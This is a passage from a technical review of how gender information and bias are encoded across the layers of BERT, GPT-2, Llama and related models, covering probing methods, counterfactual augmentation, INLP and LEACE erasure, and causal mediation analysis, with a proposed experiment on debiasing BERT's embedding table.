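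But part of the advantage may come from the search, since the best of 32 versions is likely to look better than the best of 2. Parity would also rise if BERT could no longer tell "man" from "woman", and Dawkins and colleagues don't test this directly. Ordinary accuracy fell further as they added locations. With a full projection on the sentence vector, average SNLI accuracy was 84.6% for that location alone, 77.2% with layer 11 added and 71.9% with its attention block added. Softening the projection on the sentence vector raised the last two figures to 81.9% and 79.1%.

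Although Bhardwaj and colleagues had already removed a direction at every layer, Dawkins and colleagues describe their method as the first to project gender out of BERT's internal representations. Their comparison doesn't include the embedding layer. In newer models, the middle layers may matter more. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) traces how predictions develop through the network and finds that bias from the context becomes fixed in layers 15 to 20 of a Llama model and 12 to 15 of a Qwen model. It therefore proposes correcting the output scores instead of any internal layer.

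## How much gender information each layer holds before and after debiasing

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured how easily a probe could recover a person's gender from each layer of BERT and similar models. Gender was easiest to recover at the last layer, and of the debiasing methods they tested, only pretraining the model on text with swapped genders clearly made it harder to recover there. The measure counts all gender information, including what a text states openly, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar never debiased the embedding layer alone. Their results show that gender can be hard to recover at one layer and easy at a later one, but they don't show that stereotypes return after the embedding layer has been debiased.

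### Probing by description length

Two layers can give a probe the same accuracy even if it needs far more examples to learn gender from one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes this effort. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a layer's vectors for 1,000 biographies, but only Alice knows the people's genders. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each gender costs one bit. With a probe that gives the right gender a probability p, it costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.32 bits if p is 0.8. Bob has no trained probe, so they build one as they go:

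1. Alice sends the first 100 genders at one bit each, which costs 100 bits.
2. Both train the same probe on those 100. If it gives the right gender a probability of 0.8, the next 300 cost 97 bits.
3. Both retrain the probe on all 400. If the probability is now 0.95, the last 600 cost 44 bits.

The total is 241 bits, and the compression is 1,000 / 241 ≈ 4.1. If the probe in step 2 had reached only 0.6, the total would be 365 bits and the compression 2.7, although the final probe is just as good. In general, for n labels with K possible values,

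compression = n log₂ K / (bits sent)

Voita and Titov used eleven steps, from 0.1% of the data to all of it. In one test, they probed ELMo's static input vectors for parts of speech, and then for tags they had assigned to words at random. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones.

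Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define compression as the inverse of the usual ratio, dividing the bits sent by the bits needed without a probe. By that formula, their score of 23.08 for the larger BERT would mean the probe made the message 23 times longer. But they treat high scores as a sign that gender is easy to extract, as Voita and Titov do, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. Under the usual definition, 23.08 means that each gender label took an average of 1/23.08 ≈ 0.043 bits to send. A probe that always gave the right gender a probability of 97% would get the same score.

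### Biographies that state a person's gender

The probe's examples came from Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies introduced by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019). They searched web pages for lines that start with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. A classifier has to predict the occupation from the text that follows the opening sentence. The original collection had 397,340 biographies, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used a version with 396,347.

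Most of these texts reveal the person's gender through words like "she" or a first name. De-Arteaga and colleagues also made a "scrubbed" version without first names, pronouns, or titles such as "Mr". In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, their classifiers still predicted gender correctly from the scrubbed text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, partly from words like "husband" and "women".

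Zakizadeh and Pilehvar don't mention scrubbing names and pronouns from the biographies, and their compression scores are so high that they probably didn't. A probe that is right 68.2% of the time, as older classifiers were on scrubbed text, and always equally confident needs about 0.90 bits to encode each person's gender, which is a compression of only 1.1. BERT should do better than those classifiers, but it is hard to see how it could reach 23 without names or pronouns. Most of the measured information is therefore probably gender that the biographies state.

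Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased if its compression exceeds that of an untrained network by more than an unspecified threshold. This is a poor measure of bias because it counts a model as biased just for representing "she" as female, and it could miss a model that treats every nurse as female.

### Down through the middle layers, then up

The main experiment covered both sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and Jina Embeddings, a model widely used for document retrieval. Each model was compared with a network of the same design with random weights. A random network still carries some gender information, because "he" and "she" start with different random vectors and the random attention weights spread that difference to other positions.

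All four models followed a similar pattern. Gender became harder to extract through the early and middle layers, until compression was clearly lower than in the untrained network. Compression then rose to its maximum at the last layer. The models differed most in the first layers, where the smaller BERT had little extractable gender, while the larger one had high compression from the first layer on.

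Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe this as suppression followed by reconstruction. The last layers can't recover information about a person's gender that the middle layers have lost, so the middle layers must still have contained it in a form that was harder for the probe to use. BERT's training may explain the rise, because the model needs the person's gender in a usable form near the output to predict a hidden "her" or "his". This explanation is less convincing for Jina Embeddings, since retrieving documents doesn't require choosing pronouns.

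The choice of vector could also affect the curve. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar don't say whether they averaged the vectors of all words or used the vector at a single position, such as the marker that opens every text. The marker's embedding is the same for every biography, so it contains no gender information until attention adds some from the rest of the text. If they probed the marker, this could explain part of the rise.

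*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) describes a separate experiment that did use the opening marker. Compression was 10.12 for pretrained RoBERTa and 5.61 for an untrained copy, which supports the finding that pretraining makes gender easier to extract at the end of the network. The paper reports no results for other layers.

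Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's results probably don't include the embedding output, because their plots number the smaller BERT's layers from 1 to 12, which matches its twelve transformer blocks. So the experiment doesn't establish that an unmodified BERT starts with little gender information and gains more later. It does show that low extractability in a middle layer doesn't guarantee low extractability in the last one.

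### A different pattern in Llama

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, included the embedding output when they probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a GPT-style model with 28 layers. They took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style used features that are more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", and the other used features more common in men's. They then added "Sign off as" and a common male or female name. Linear probes tried to predict the writing style and the gender of the name from each layer:

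| Layer | Writing style | Gender of the name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding output) | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.962 | – |
| 5 (peak for both) | 0.988 | 0.717 |
| Most later layers | above 0.96 | 0.61 to 0.68 |

The result for writing style suggests a problem with layer 0, so this pattern may not mean that gender information is absent from the embedding and appears in the layers above. Van Koevering and Field say they averaged the vectors over all positions. At the embedding output, that gives the average of the static embeddings, which depends on which words the request contains. The two styles use different words. In the email requests, for example, the female-associated version had 9.0 hedges on average and the male-associated one 3.3. A linear probe should easily pick up some of this difference, yet at layer 0 it did no better than guessing.

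A probe that read only the last position could produce this result. Chat models usually end every request with the same marker, whose embedding is identical for all requests. The probe would then perform at chance at layer 0, but could succeed at layer 1 because attention had copied gender information to the marker. Whether or not this happened, the chance result is weak evidence that Llama's embedding table lacks gender information.

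If Van Koevering and Field did average over the word pieces in each request, the 0.717 accuracy for names is also hard to interpret. In a request of 100 word pieces, a one-piece name contributes only 1% of the average at the embedding output, so even a strongly gendered name would leave a faint signal. The probe also had to find that signal among 3,072 numbers using about 1,650 training examples. The low accuracy may therefore be due more to the averaging and the small sample than to a lack of gender information in the name's own vector. But the same few names appeared many times, so the probe could have learned to recognise individual names instead of gender in general.

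When GPT-4 answered the same kind of requests, the names had virtually no effect on the complexity of its answers or their use of features such as hedges. But the probes were applied to Llama, so this doesn't show whether the gender information they detected affects Llama's answers.

Other recent results vary with the method. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will choose a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one or "unknown". Most were accurate, and the few poor ones all came from the earliest layers. The choice these probes predict is closer to bias than a name's gender is, but any choice of answer should be easier to predict from later layers, where more of the computation is complete. The method in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) finds more gender-related neurons in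 the early layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, while competing methods find more in later layers.

### Debiasing during pretraining and afterwards

Counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the training text instead of the vectors, worked best in Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's experiments. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested a version of it in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. A program finds sentences with gendered words, such as "the man who pioneered the church", and creates a copy with "woman" in place of "man". If a corpus has 90 sentences in which a nurse is "she" and 10 in which a nurse is "he", adding the swapped copies gives 100 of each, so "nurse" no longer predicts the pronoun. Developers can pretrain a new model on this text or continue training an existing one on it.

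Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also tested higher dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training, and Webster and colleagues expected more dropout to weaken associations between words. The table compares last-layer compression with three tests of the model's word predictions. The ideal score is 50 on CrowS-Pairs and 100 on the other two. The StereoSet score in the table combines measures of stereotyping and language modelling, so it isn't comparable with StereoSet scores where 50 is neutral.

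| Model | Compression | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet (combined) | DiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT, original | 23.08 | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| Augmentation during pretraining | 11.98 | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 |
| Augmentation afterwards | 20.34 | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 |
| Smaller BERT, original | 23.47 | 58.02 | 62.02 | 63.91 |
| Higher dropout afterwards | 24.63 | 57.25 | 66.45 | 68.59 |

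Augmentation during pretraining nearly halved the compression, to 11.98, but gender was still easy to extract. Halving the compression doesn't mean that half of the gender information is gone. A probe would score 11.98 if it always gave the right gender a probability of 94%, and the original model's score corresponds to 97%.

Applying the same method afterwards lowered compression only slightly but improved the DiFair score, which measures gender neutrality, just as much. In the smaller BERT, higher dropout improved all three output scores while compression rose. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar see this as a disconnect between debiasing a model's outputs and debiasing its internal representations, and conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during training.

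The disconnect is less surprising if the compression score mostly reflects stated gender. Swapping "he" and "she" consistently throughout a text removes the link between nurses and women, but predicting "her" later in the text still requires the information that a particular nurse is "she". Successful augmentation could therefore leave compression almost unchanged. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, however, describe replacing gendered words with neutral ones, not swapping them. If they did use neutral words, the model would be trained on less text that requires tracking gender, which could explain the lower compression.

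Differences between pretraining runs are another possible explanation, because a model pretrained from scratch differs from the original BERT in its random starting weights as well as its data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) tested 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, each with a pronoun-resolution system on top. It measured bias as the correlation between the system's preference for linking "she" to an occupation and the share of women in that occupation. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 seeds.

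The same experiments compared the two ways of using augmented text. Continued training on it for 50,000 steps lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). Another 25 models, pretrained from scratch on such text for two million steps, averaged 0.19, which was not significantly different from 0.26 (p = 0.13). On this measure, debiasing after pretraining achieved most of the improvement. This result weakens the case that bias can only be removed during pretraining, although the measure is different from compression.

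### Orthogonal projection

Of the tested methods, orthogonal projection is the closest to projecting gender out of an embedding table. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe it as a linear projection applied to a trained model's intermediate vectors. They credit it to Kaneko and Bollegala, whose own method fine-tunes the whole network. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar plot orthogonal projection's effect on compression without giving numbers, and count it among the methods that failed to reduce gender information.

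The outputs did improve on most tests. In the smaller BERT, the CrowS-Pairs score moved from 58.02 to 53.44 and the combined StereoSet score rose from 62.02 to 66.00. Its DiFair score, however, fell from 63.91 to 60.46. RoBERTa improved on all three tests.

None of these results come from editing the embedding table alone. Compression on these biographies would also be a poor measure of such an edit, because debiasing methods usually leave "she" and "he" gendered. Compression could therefore stay close to 23 even if every stereotype were gone. A better test would use texts that never reveal the person's gender and check whether occupation words still move towards the male or female side in later layers.

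### Fine-tuning on occupations

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also fine-tuned three of the models to predict the 28 occupations, for five passes through the data. Compression fell sharply in all three, most in the last layers, where it had been highest. In many cases it fell below that of untrained networks fine-tuned on the same task. Orgad and colleagues had found the same for RoBERTa. Fine-tuning on occupations reduced compression at the opening marker from 10.12 to 4.12, below the 5.61 of a network with random weights.

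How much gender information can be extracted from the last layers depends on the task the model learned most recently, because predicting hidden words often requires information about a person's gender and predicting an occupation mostly doesn't.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the bias in a fine-tuned model may be in the classifier on top, not in the layers below. The classifier's weights can turn a small amount of gender information into biased decisions. But its only input is the last layer's vector, so it can't treat a man and a woman differently if their vectors are the same. In Orgad and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, that vector still held a lot of gender information. The probe's compression of 4.12 corresponds to a probability of about 85% for the right gender. The probe couldn't have inferred gender from the occupation alone, because they had balanced men and women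 within each occupation in its data.

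## Erasing a property at one layer and looking for it in the next

A direct way to test whether a property returns is to erase it at one layer, check that a probe can no longer find it there, run the remaining layers on the edited vectors, and probe again. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this in the smaller BERT. When BERT could see the word and its part of speech (noun, verb and so on) was erased in an early layer, most of the information came back. That result is about grammar, and no published study appears to have run the same test on gender in a text transformer after erasing it from the embedding layer alone.

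### Removing directions until a probe fails

Elazar and colleagues erased properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project out every direction that the classifier's weights use.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until the classifier scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class.

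One round is rarely enough, because a new classifier can usually find the property along other directions. Elazar and colleagues sorted words into 12 parts of speech, so each round removed up to 12 directions. At BERT's last layer, a probe originally classified 92.3% of words correctly, while always guessing the most common class would get 31.8%. Lowering the probe's accuracy to that level took 22 rounds, which removed 264 directions from vectors with 768 entries.

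### Part of speech after erasure in BERT

For the recovery test, they erased part of speech from one layer, ran the rest of BERT and trained new probes on every later layer. When the word was unmasked, erasing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 5.72 to 12.69 points. Erasing it from a higher layer lowered their accuracy by 16.57 to 46.39 points.

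One likely reason for the recovery is that, after the erasure, the vector for "nurse" still differs from the vectors for other words. A later block that responds to "nurse" can restore the information that it is a noun. If the erasure is near the last layer, fewer blocks are left to do this.

The pattern reversed when BERT had to infer a hidden word from its context. Part of speech was much harder to recover after erasure in the lower layers than in the upper ones. After erasure at layer 2, probes at later layers identified the part of speech correctly only 32.7% to 42.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Without erasure, a probe at the last layer is right for 84.4% of hidden words.

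So an early erasure can last, at least by this measure. The reason is unclear, because attention should still have been able to bring in clues from the rest of the sentence. Elazar and colleagues apparently applied the projection to every position except special markers, such as the one that opens a text, so it may also have damaged the vectors of the surrounding words. They don't describe a control with random directions for this experiment, and they say the findings need further research.

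They also measured how much each erasure harmed BERT's word predictions, this time with the removal of random directions as the control. For visible words, the harm was greatest at layer 11, where accuracy was 40.99 points lower than in the control. That fits the recovery results, since part of speech was also hardest to recover after erasure in the upper layers.

### LEACE: making the class averages equal

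INLP stops when one particular classifier fails. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that every linear classifier fails if and only if all classes have the same average vector. For gender, the average male vector must equal the average female one. "Fails" here means that no linear classifier can get a lower average loss than is possible by always making the same prediction. The result holds for all convex losses, including the standard ones for training classifiers.

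A linear classifier's average score for a class is the score it gives to that class's average vector. If the average vectors for men and women are equal, their average scores are equal too, and by Jensen's inequality, variation around that shared average cannot lower a convex loss. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, a classifier can use the difference to lower its loss.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors the least, measured by the average squared distance:

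r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the vectors. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the vectors so they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened vectors correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the part of x that is correlated with the concept.

With two classes, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − c(x)δ, where c(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

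where δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose two male words have the vectors (3, 2) and (1, 0), and two female words have (0, 1) and (−4, −3). The class averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so δ = (4, 2), and μ is zero. The two entries have variances of 6.5 and 3.5 and a covariance of 4.5. With these numbers, c(x) is half the difference between the two entries of x:

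| Word | x | c(x) | r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male 1 | (3, 2) | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| Male 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (−1, −1) |
| Female 1 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | (2, 2) |
| Female 2 | (−4, −3) | −0.5 | (−2, −2) |

Both class averages are now (0, 0). LEACE moved each vector by a squared distance of 5. An ordinary projection along δ would also make the averages equal, but it would move the vectors by an average squared distance of 9.5. Projecting out "he" minus "she" doesn't guarantee that the averages of all male and female words will be equal, because it only makes the vectors for those two words equal.

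### Why the guarantee ends at the next nonlinear step

If the next step in the network were linear, the class averages would stay equal and the guarantee would still hold. But a transformer's blocks are nonlinear. In the example, a feed-forward block can compute the absolute value of the first entry, which is 1 for the male words and 2 for the female words, so a linear probe at the next layer can separate them again.

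Real word vectors also contain such traces. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a classifier could still predict gender from GloVe's static embeddings with 96.3% accuracy after LEACE, compared with 100% before and 50% by guessing. Two nonlinear erasure methods reduced this to about 53%, but they also lowered the vectors' score on a word-similarity test from 0.70 to below 0.60, while LEACE lowered it only to 0.69. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can block all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

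A transformer can restore an erased property within the next layer. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a model that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They applied LEACE to the first block's output to erase information about how spread out a galaxy looks. Before the erasure, a linear probe explained 90.3% of the variance in this property, and afterward it explained none. After the second block's attention step, a new probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model.

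The erasure still had a lasting effect. At the end of the network, a probe for a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, explained 86.5% of the variance, compared with 91.8% without the erasure. This drop was larger than with a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels. So even when a probe can fully recover an erased property, the erasure may have changed what the model can do with it.

### How much else the erasure removes

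INLP often removes far more than the property it targets, which makes the recovery results in BERT harder to interpret. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared three methods on BERT's vectors for visible words. Mean projection, the third method, takes the difference between each class's average and the average of the other classes, and projects all these differences out at once. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word (94.12% without any edit), and how often it did so after losing the same number of random directions:

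| Tags erased | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 coarse | INLP | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| 12 coarse | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |
| 12 coarse | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |
| 45 fine | INLP | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| 45 fine | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| 45 fine | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |

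For the fine tags, INLP removed 765 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and removing random directions did even more damage, so INLP's effect on BERT isn't evidence about the tags in particular. Elazar and colleagues had found a clear effect, with 12.31% accuracy after erasure and 56.47% in the control, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't reproduce it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in INLP, which needed more rounds in their replication. Their figures come from a single run, though they report that other runs gave similar results.

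The choice of erasure method also affects which layers seem to matter. Belrose and colleagues repeated the word-prediction test, erasing part of speech from one layer at a time. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, after removing 360 dimensions. LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

Neither study repeated the recovery probes, so INLP's general damage could partly explain the low accuracy after erasure at layer 2, and recovery might be stronger after a smaller edit. The opposite result is more secure, because part of speech came back after early erasure when the word was visible, despite any such damage.

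### Erasing at every layer

If each layer can restore a property, one option is to erase it again after each layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They work upwards one layer at a time, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did with BERT, but fit a new LEACE eraser at each layer instead of projecting out one gender direction. They fit the erasers in order because each erasure changes the vectors in all later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited model may leave some of the concept in place.

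Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven GPT-style models of the LLaMA and Pythia families. They measured how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better predictions:

| Model | Original | Random directions erased | Part of speech scrubbed | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
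| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech made the models much worse, while erasing random directions hardly affected them. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a method that predicts using only the frequency of each word piece. Predicting almost every word requires grammar, so scrubbing gender should do less damage. Belrose and colleagues did not scrub gender, but they call for tests on concepts narrower than part of speech.

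Their gender experiment was a separate one, with no later layers to recover anything. They took the last-layer vector at BERT's opening marker for the biographies in Bias in Bios, erased gender with LEACE, and found that linear classifiers could then predict a person's gender no better than chance. They also measured bias in a linear classifier that predicts occupations, using the gap between men and women in how often it recognises their real occupation:

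| Vectors and classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The gap more than halved at first, but retraining the classifier on the erased vectors brought most of it back. Even a linear classifier can restore the gap, because LEACE equalizes the average vectors of men and women overall, not within each occupation. Male and female nurses, for example, can still have different average vectors if other occupations differ in the opposite direction. If a retrained linear classifier can undo much of the improvement, a linear guarantee at the embedding layer offers little protection against the twelve nonlinear layers that follow.

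### The closest tests on gender

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, tested whether gender returns after erasure in two speech-recognition models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They used LEACE to erase the speaker's gender from the input to every layer, then trained linear probes on each layer's erased input and its output. The probes on the erased inputs performed close to chance. In the early layers, the probes on the outputs recovered gender almost entirely, so a single layer was enough to restore it. In the last two layers, the output probes recovered none of it.

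Krishnan and colleagues also trained a nonlinear probe on the erased inputs and found that gender was still there in a form that linear probes miss, especially in the early layers. Some of the recovery therefore came from layers making this leftover information linear again. In the last layers, gender was concentrated at the start and end of the recording, which they think made it easier to erase permanently.

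Scrubbing had little effect on Wav2Vec2's transcripts. On one set of recordings, the share of wrong words rose from 23.96% to 24.18%. HuBERT's share rose more, from 19.23% to 21.57%.

These results are a reason for caution about early erasure, but speech differs from text. A speaker's voice can carry signs of gender throughout a recording, and recognising gender from them isn't stereotyping. When a text doesn't specify someone's gender, an occupation word provides only an association with gender.

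van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, did erase gender from the input embeddings alone, and their model was trained on text. But it was an LSTM, a recurrent network and not a transformer. They applied INLP to its word vectors, left the other weights unchanged and measured bias at the last hidden state. For each of 54 occupations, they compared sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. The bias score was the difference between the two similarities.

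In the fully trained model, the average bias fell to just above 0.01. Three rounds of INLP gave most of the benefit with little harm to the model's word predictions. Erasing worked less well on a copy from early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to gender being less concentrated in the embeddings at that stage. By the end of training, a classifier could tell male from female words with about 90% accuracy using a single entry of each vector, compared with about 93% using every entry.

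This result doesn't establish that debiasing the embedding can be enough, because INLP changed all the word vectors, including those for "man" and "woman". If those two vectors become nearly identical, so do the network's inputs for the sentences about a man and a woman, and the bias score falls towards zero whatever gender the network associates with janitors. A stronger test would leave the vectors for "man" and "woman" unchanged and erase gender only from those for occupations.

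### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could run the missing test on BERT with existing tools. They would need a few hundred occupation words, each labelled male or female by the pronoun that the original model prefers, and sentences that leave the person's gender open, such as "The nurse said that the train was late". The test would then have five steps:

1. Fit LEACE to the embedding rows of the occupation words and apply it only to those words, so that "he" and "she" keep their vectors. Use a separate copy of the table for the output, because BERT's embeddings are tied.
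2. Train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the erased embedding output.
3. Run the unchanged layers and train new probes at the occupation word in each one.
4. Compare every layer with the same layer of the original BERT, and with a BERT that has lost random directions instead.
5. Hide a pronoun later in each sentence and measure the probabilities of "he" and "she".

With only a few hundred words, even a linear probe could memorise the labels, so the probes need to be tested on occupations that neither they nor the eraser saw in training.

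If both the linear and nonlinear probes fail at the embedding output but a linear probe succeeds at layer 4, the transformer blocks have probably added the association through weights that respond to particular occupations. If the nonlinear probe already succeeds at the embedding output, the later layers may only have made the remaining traces easier for a linear probe to detect. Repeating the test with LEACE applied at every layer would show how much of the pronoun preference depends on either kind of recovery.

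The pronoun probabilities are needed in all these cases, because the probes alone can't show whether BERT still prefers "she" for nurses.

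## Changing individual components to see which ones carry bias

Researchers can test whether a part of a model affects its choice of pronoun by changing that part while the model runs. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) did this with GPT-2 and found the strongest effects in the word embeddings and the first layer. Later studies of other models identified other layers, largely because they measured different things. Switching off the components they identified sometimes increased the bias. None of these studies removed gender from the embedding layer alone. The strong effect in GPT-2's embeddings is a good reason to edit them, but it doesn't show that editing them would be enough to remove bias from the later layers.

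### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. Vig and colleagues treated each component of GPT-2 like the aspirin, because the input text changes the component and the component changes the prediction.

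They measured bias as y, the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so y was about 13.1. Three effects follow from this (the values 0.28 and 11.2 are made up):

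- The total effect is the relative change in y when "man" replaces "nurse", which is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.
- The indirect effect of a component is the relative change in y when the text still says "nurse" but the component takes the value it would have had for "man". If this raises y to 0.28, the indirect effect is 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1.
- The direct effect is the relative change in y when the text says "man" but the component keeps its value for "nurse". If y is then 11.2, the direct effect is 11.2 / 0.14 − 1 = 79.

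A model can have a large total effect without being biased. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a y of 1 for "nurse", but it should still prefer "he" after "The man said that". If y for "man" stayed at 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. The method therefore traces the factual gender of "man" as well as the stereotype about nurses.

Vig and colleagues combined 169 occupations with 17 sentence openings. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small, 225 in the largest version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. In GPT-2 small, the average was 129 for occupations with a female stereotype and 15 for those with a male one.

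### Neurons and attention heads in GPT-2

In this study, a neuron is one entry of the vector at the occupation word, such as one of the 768 numbers at "nurse" in GPT-2 small. Vig and colleagues found that, among the top 5% of neurons in each layer, the indirect effects were strongest at the embedding output and after the first layer, fell sharply after that, and rose slightly again in the middle layers. Changing about 4% of GPT-2 small's neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of those neurons were in the embedding output or the first layer.

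The effect must decline from the bottom of the network to the top. If we replace the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man", the model receives the input "The man said that", so we get the total effect regardless of where the stereotype is stored. Replacing the vector at "nurse" after the last layer has no effect, because GPT-2 predicts the pronoun from the vector at "that". The effect falls to zero between these points as attention copies gender from the occupation to later words. Vig and colleagues changed only some of the neurons in each layer, so this doesn't fully explain their curve, but it makes a high value at the embedding output weak evidence that the stereotype is stored there.

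The five other models tested also didn't show the same sharp early drop. In most of them, including BERT, the effects declined more gradually. In Transformer-XL, another model that predicts the next word, the effects rose through the first third of the layers.

When the neurons of GPT-2 small are changed one at a time, their effects add up to 4.0, compared with an effect of 112.3 when all are changed at once. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce each other. But part of this gap comes from measuring effects as ratios. If ten neurons each double y, their separate effects add up to 10, while their joint effect is 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023, even though no neuron depends on another.

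To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used WinoBias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. They swapped "she" for "he", recorded each head's attention weights, and inserted those weights while the model processed the original sentence. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six that the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5.

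The effects were much smaller here, with a total effect of 0.25 for the 87 sentences that showed it most clearly and 0.12 for all 160. The test also concerned only where heads attend, not what information they copy. So the two experiments are compatible, because the embeddings and first layer had the most influence on the gender of an occupation word, while the middle layers had the most influence on which person a pronoun refers to.

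### Which neurons changed after debiasing

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner applied the same analysis to versions of GPT-2 small that they had debiased through further training, either on text with swapped genders or with higher dropout. They also fine-tuned versions of the model to detect toxic comments. The indirect effects were concentrated in the embedding output and the first layer, where the neurons also changed the most from the original model. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the associations behind gender bias may originate in these layers and recommend that future work focus there.

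This finding supports starting with the embedding layer. It agrees with the earlier result for GPT-2 and comes from comparing a model before and after debiasing. But the training wasn't limited to the embedding table, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if only the embeddings had changed. The layers with the largest effects also had the most room to change.

The average total effect fell from 2.87 in the original model to 2.05 with swapped genders and 1.86 with higher dropout. It fell to 0.12 in the version fine-tuned on toxic comments without debiasing. In the detailed results, the largest changes in the first two layers are associated with fine-tuning. A total effect of 0.12 means the model barely distinguishes "The man said that" from "The nurse said that". Fine-tuning probably damaged its ability to use stated gender, which isn't the same as removing a stereotype.

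These totals also need some caution because the original model's overall average of 2.87 is lower than its averages for both male occupations (3.96) and female ones (30.23), when it should lie between them. Other measures didn't show the same improvement. With higher dropout, the CrowS-Pairs score moved from 56.9 to 57.6, slightly further from the neutral 50, and the SEAT-7 score rose from −0.02 to 0.85.

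### Reading a prediction from every layer

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. It applies the output matrix to that layer's vector instead of the final layer's. Prakash and Lee (2023), in *Layered Bias*, used it on LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and OPT, three GPT-style models from Meta with about 7 billion parameters each. The pattern across layers differed between models, datasets and kinds of bias, but stereotyping generally increased from the first layer and peaked in the later ones.

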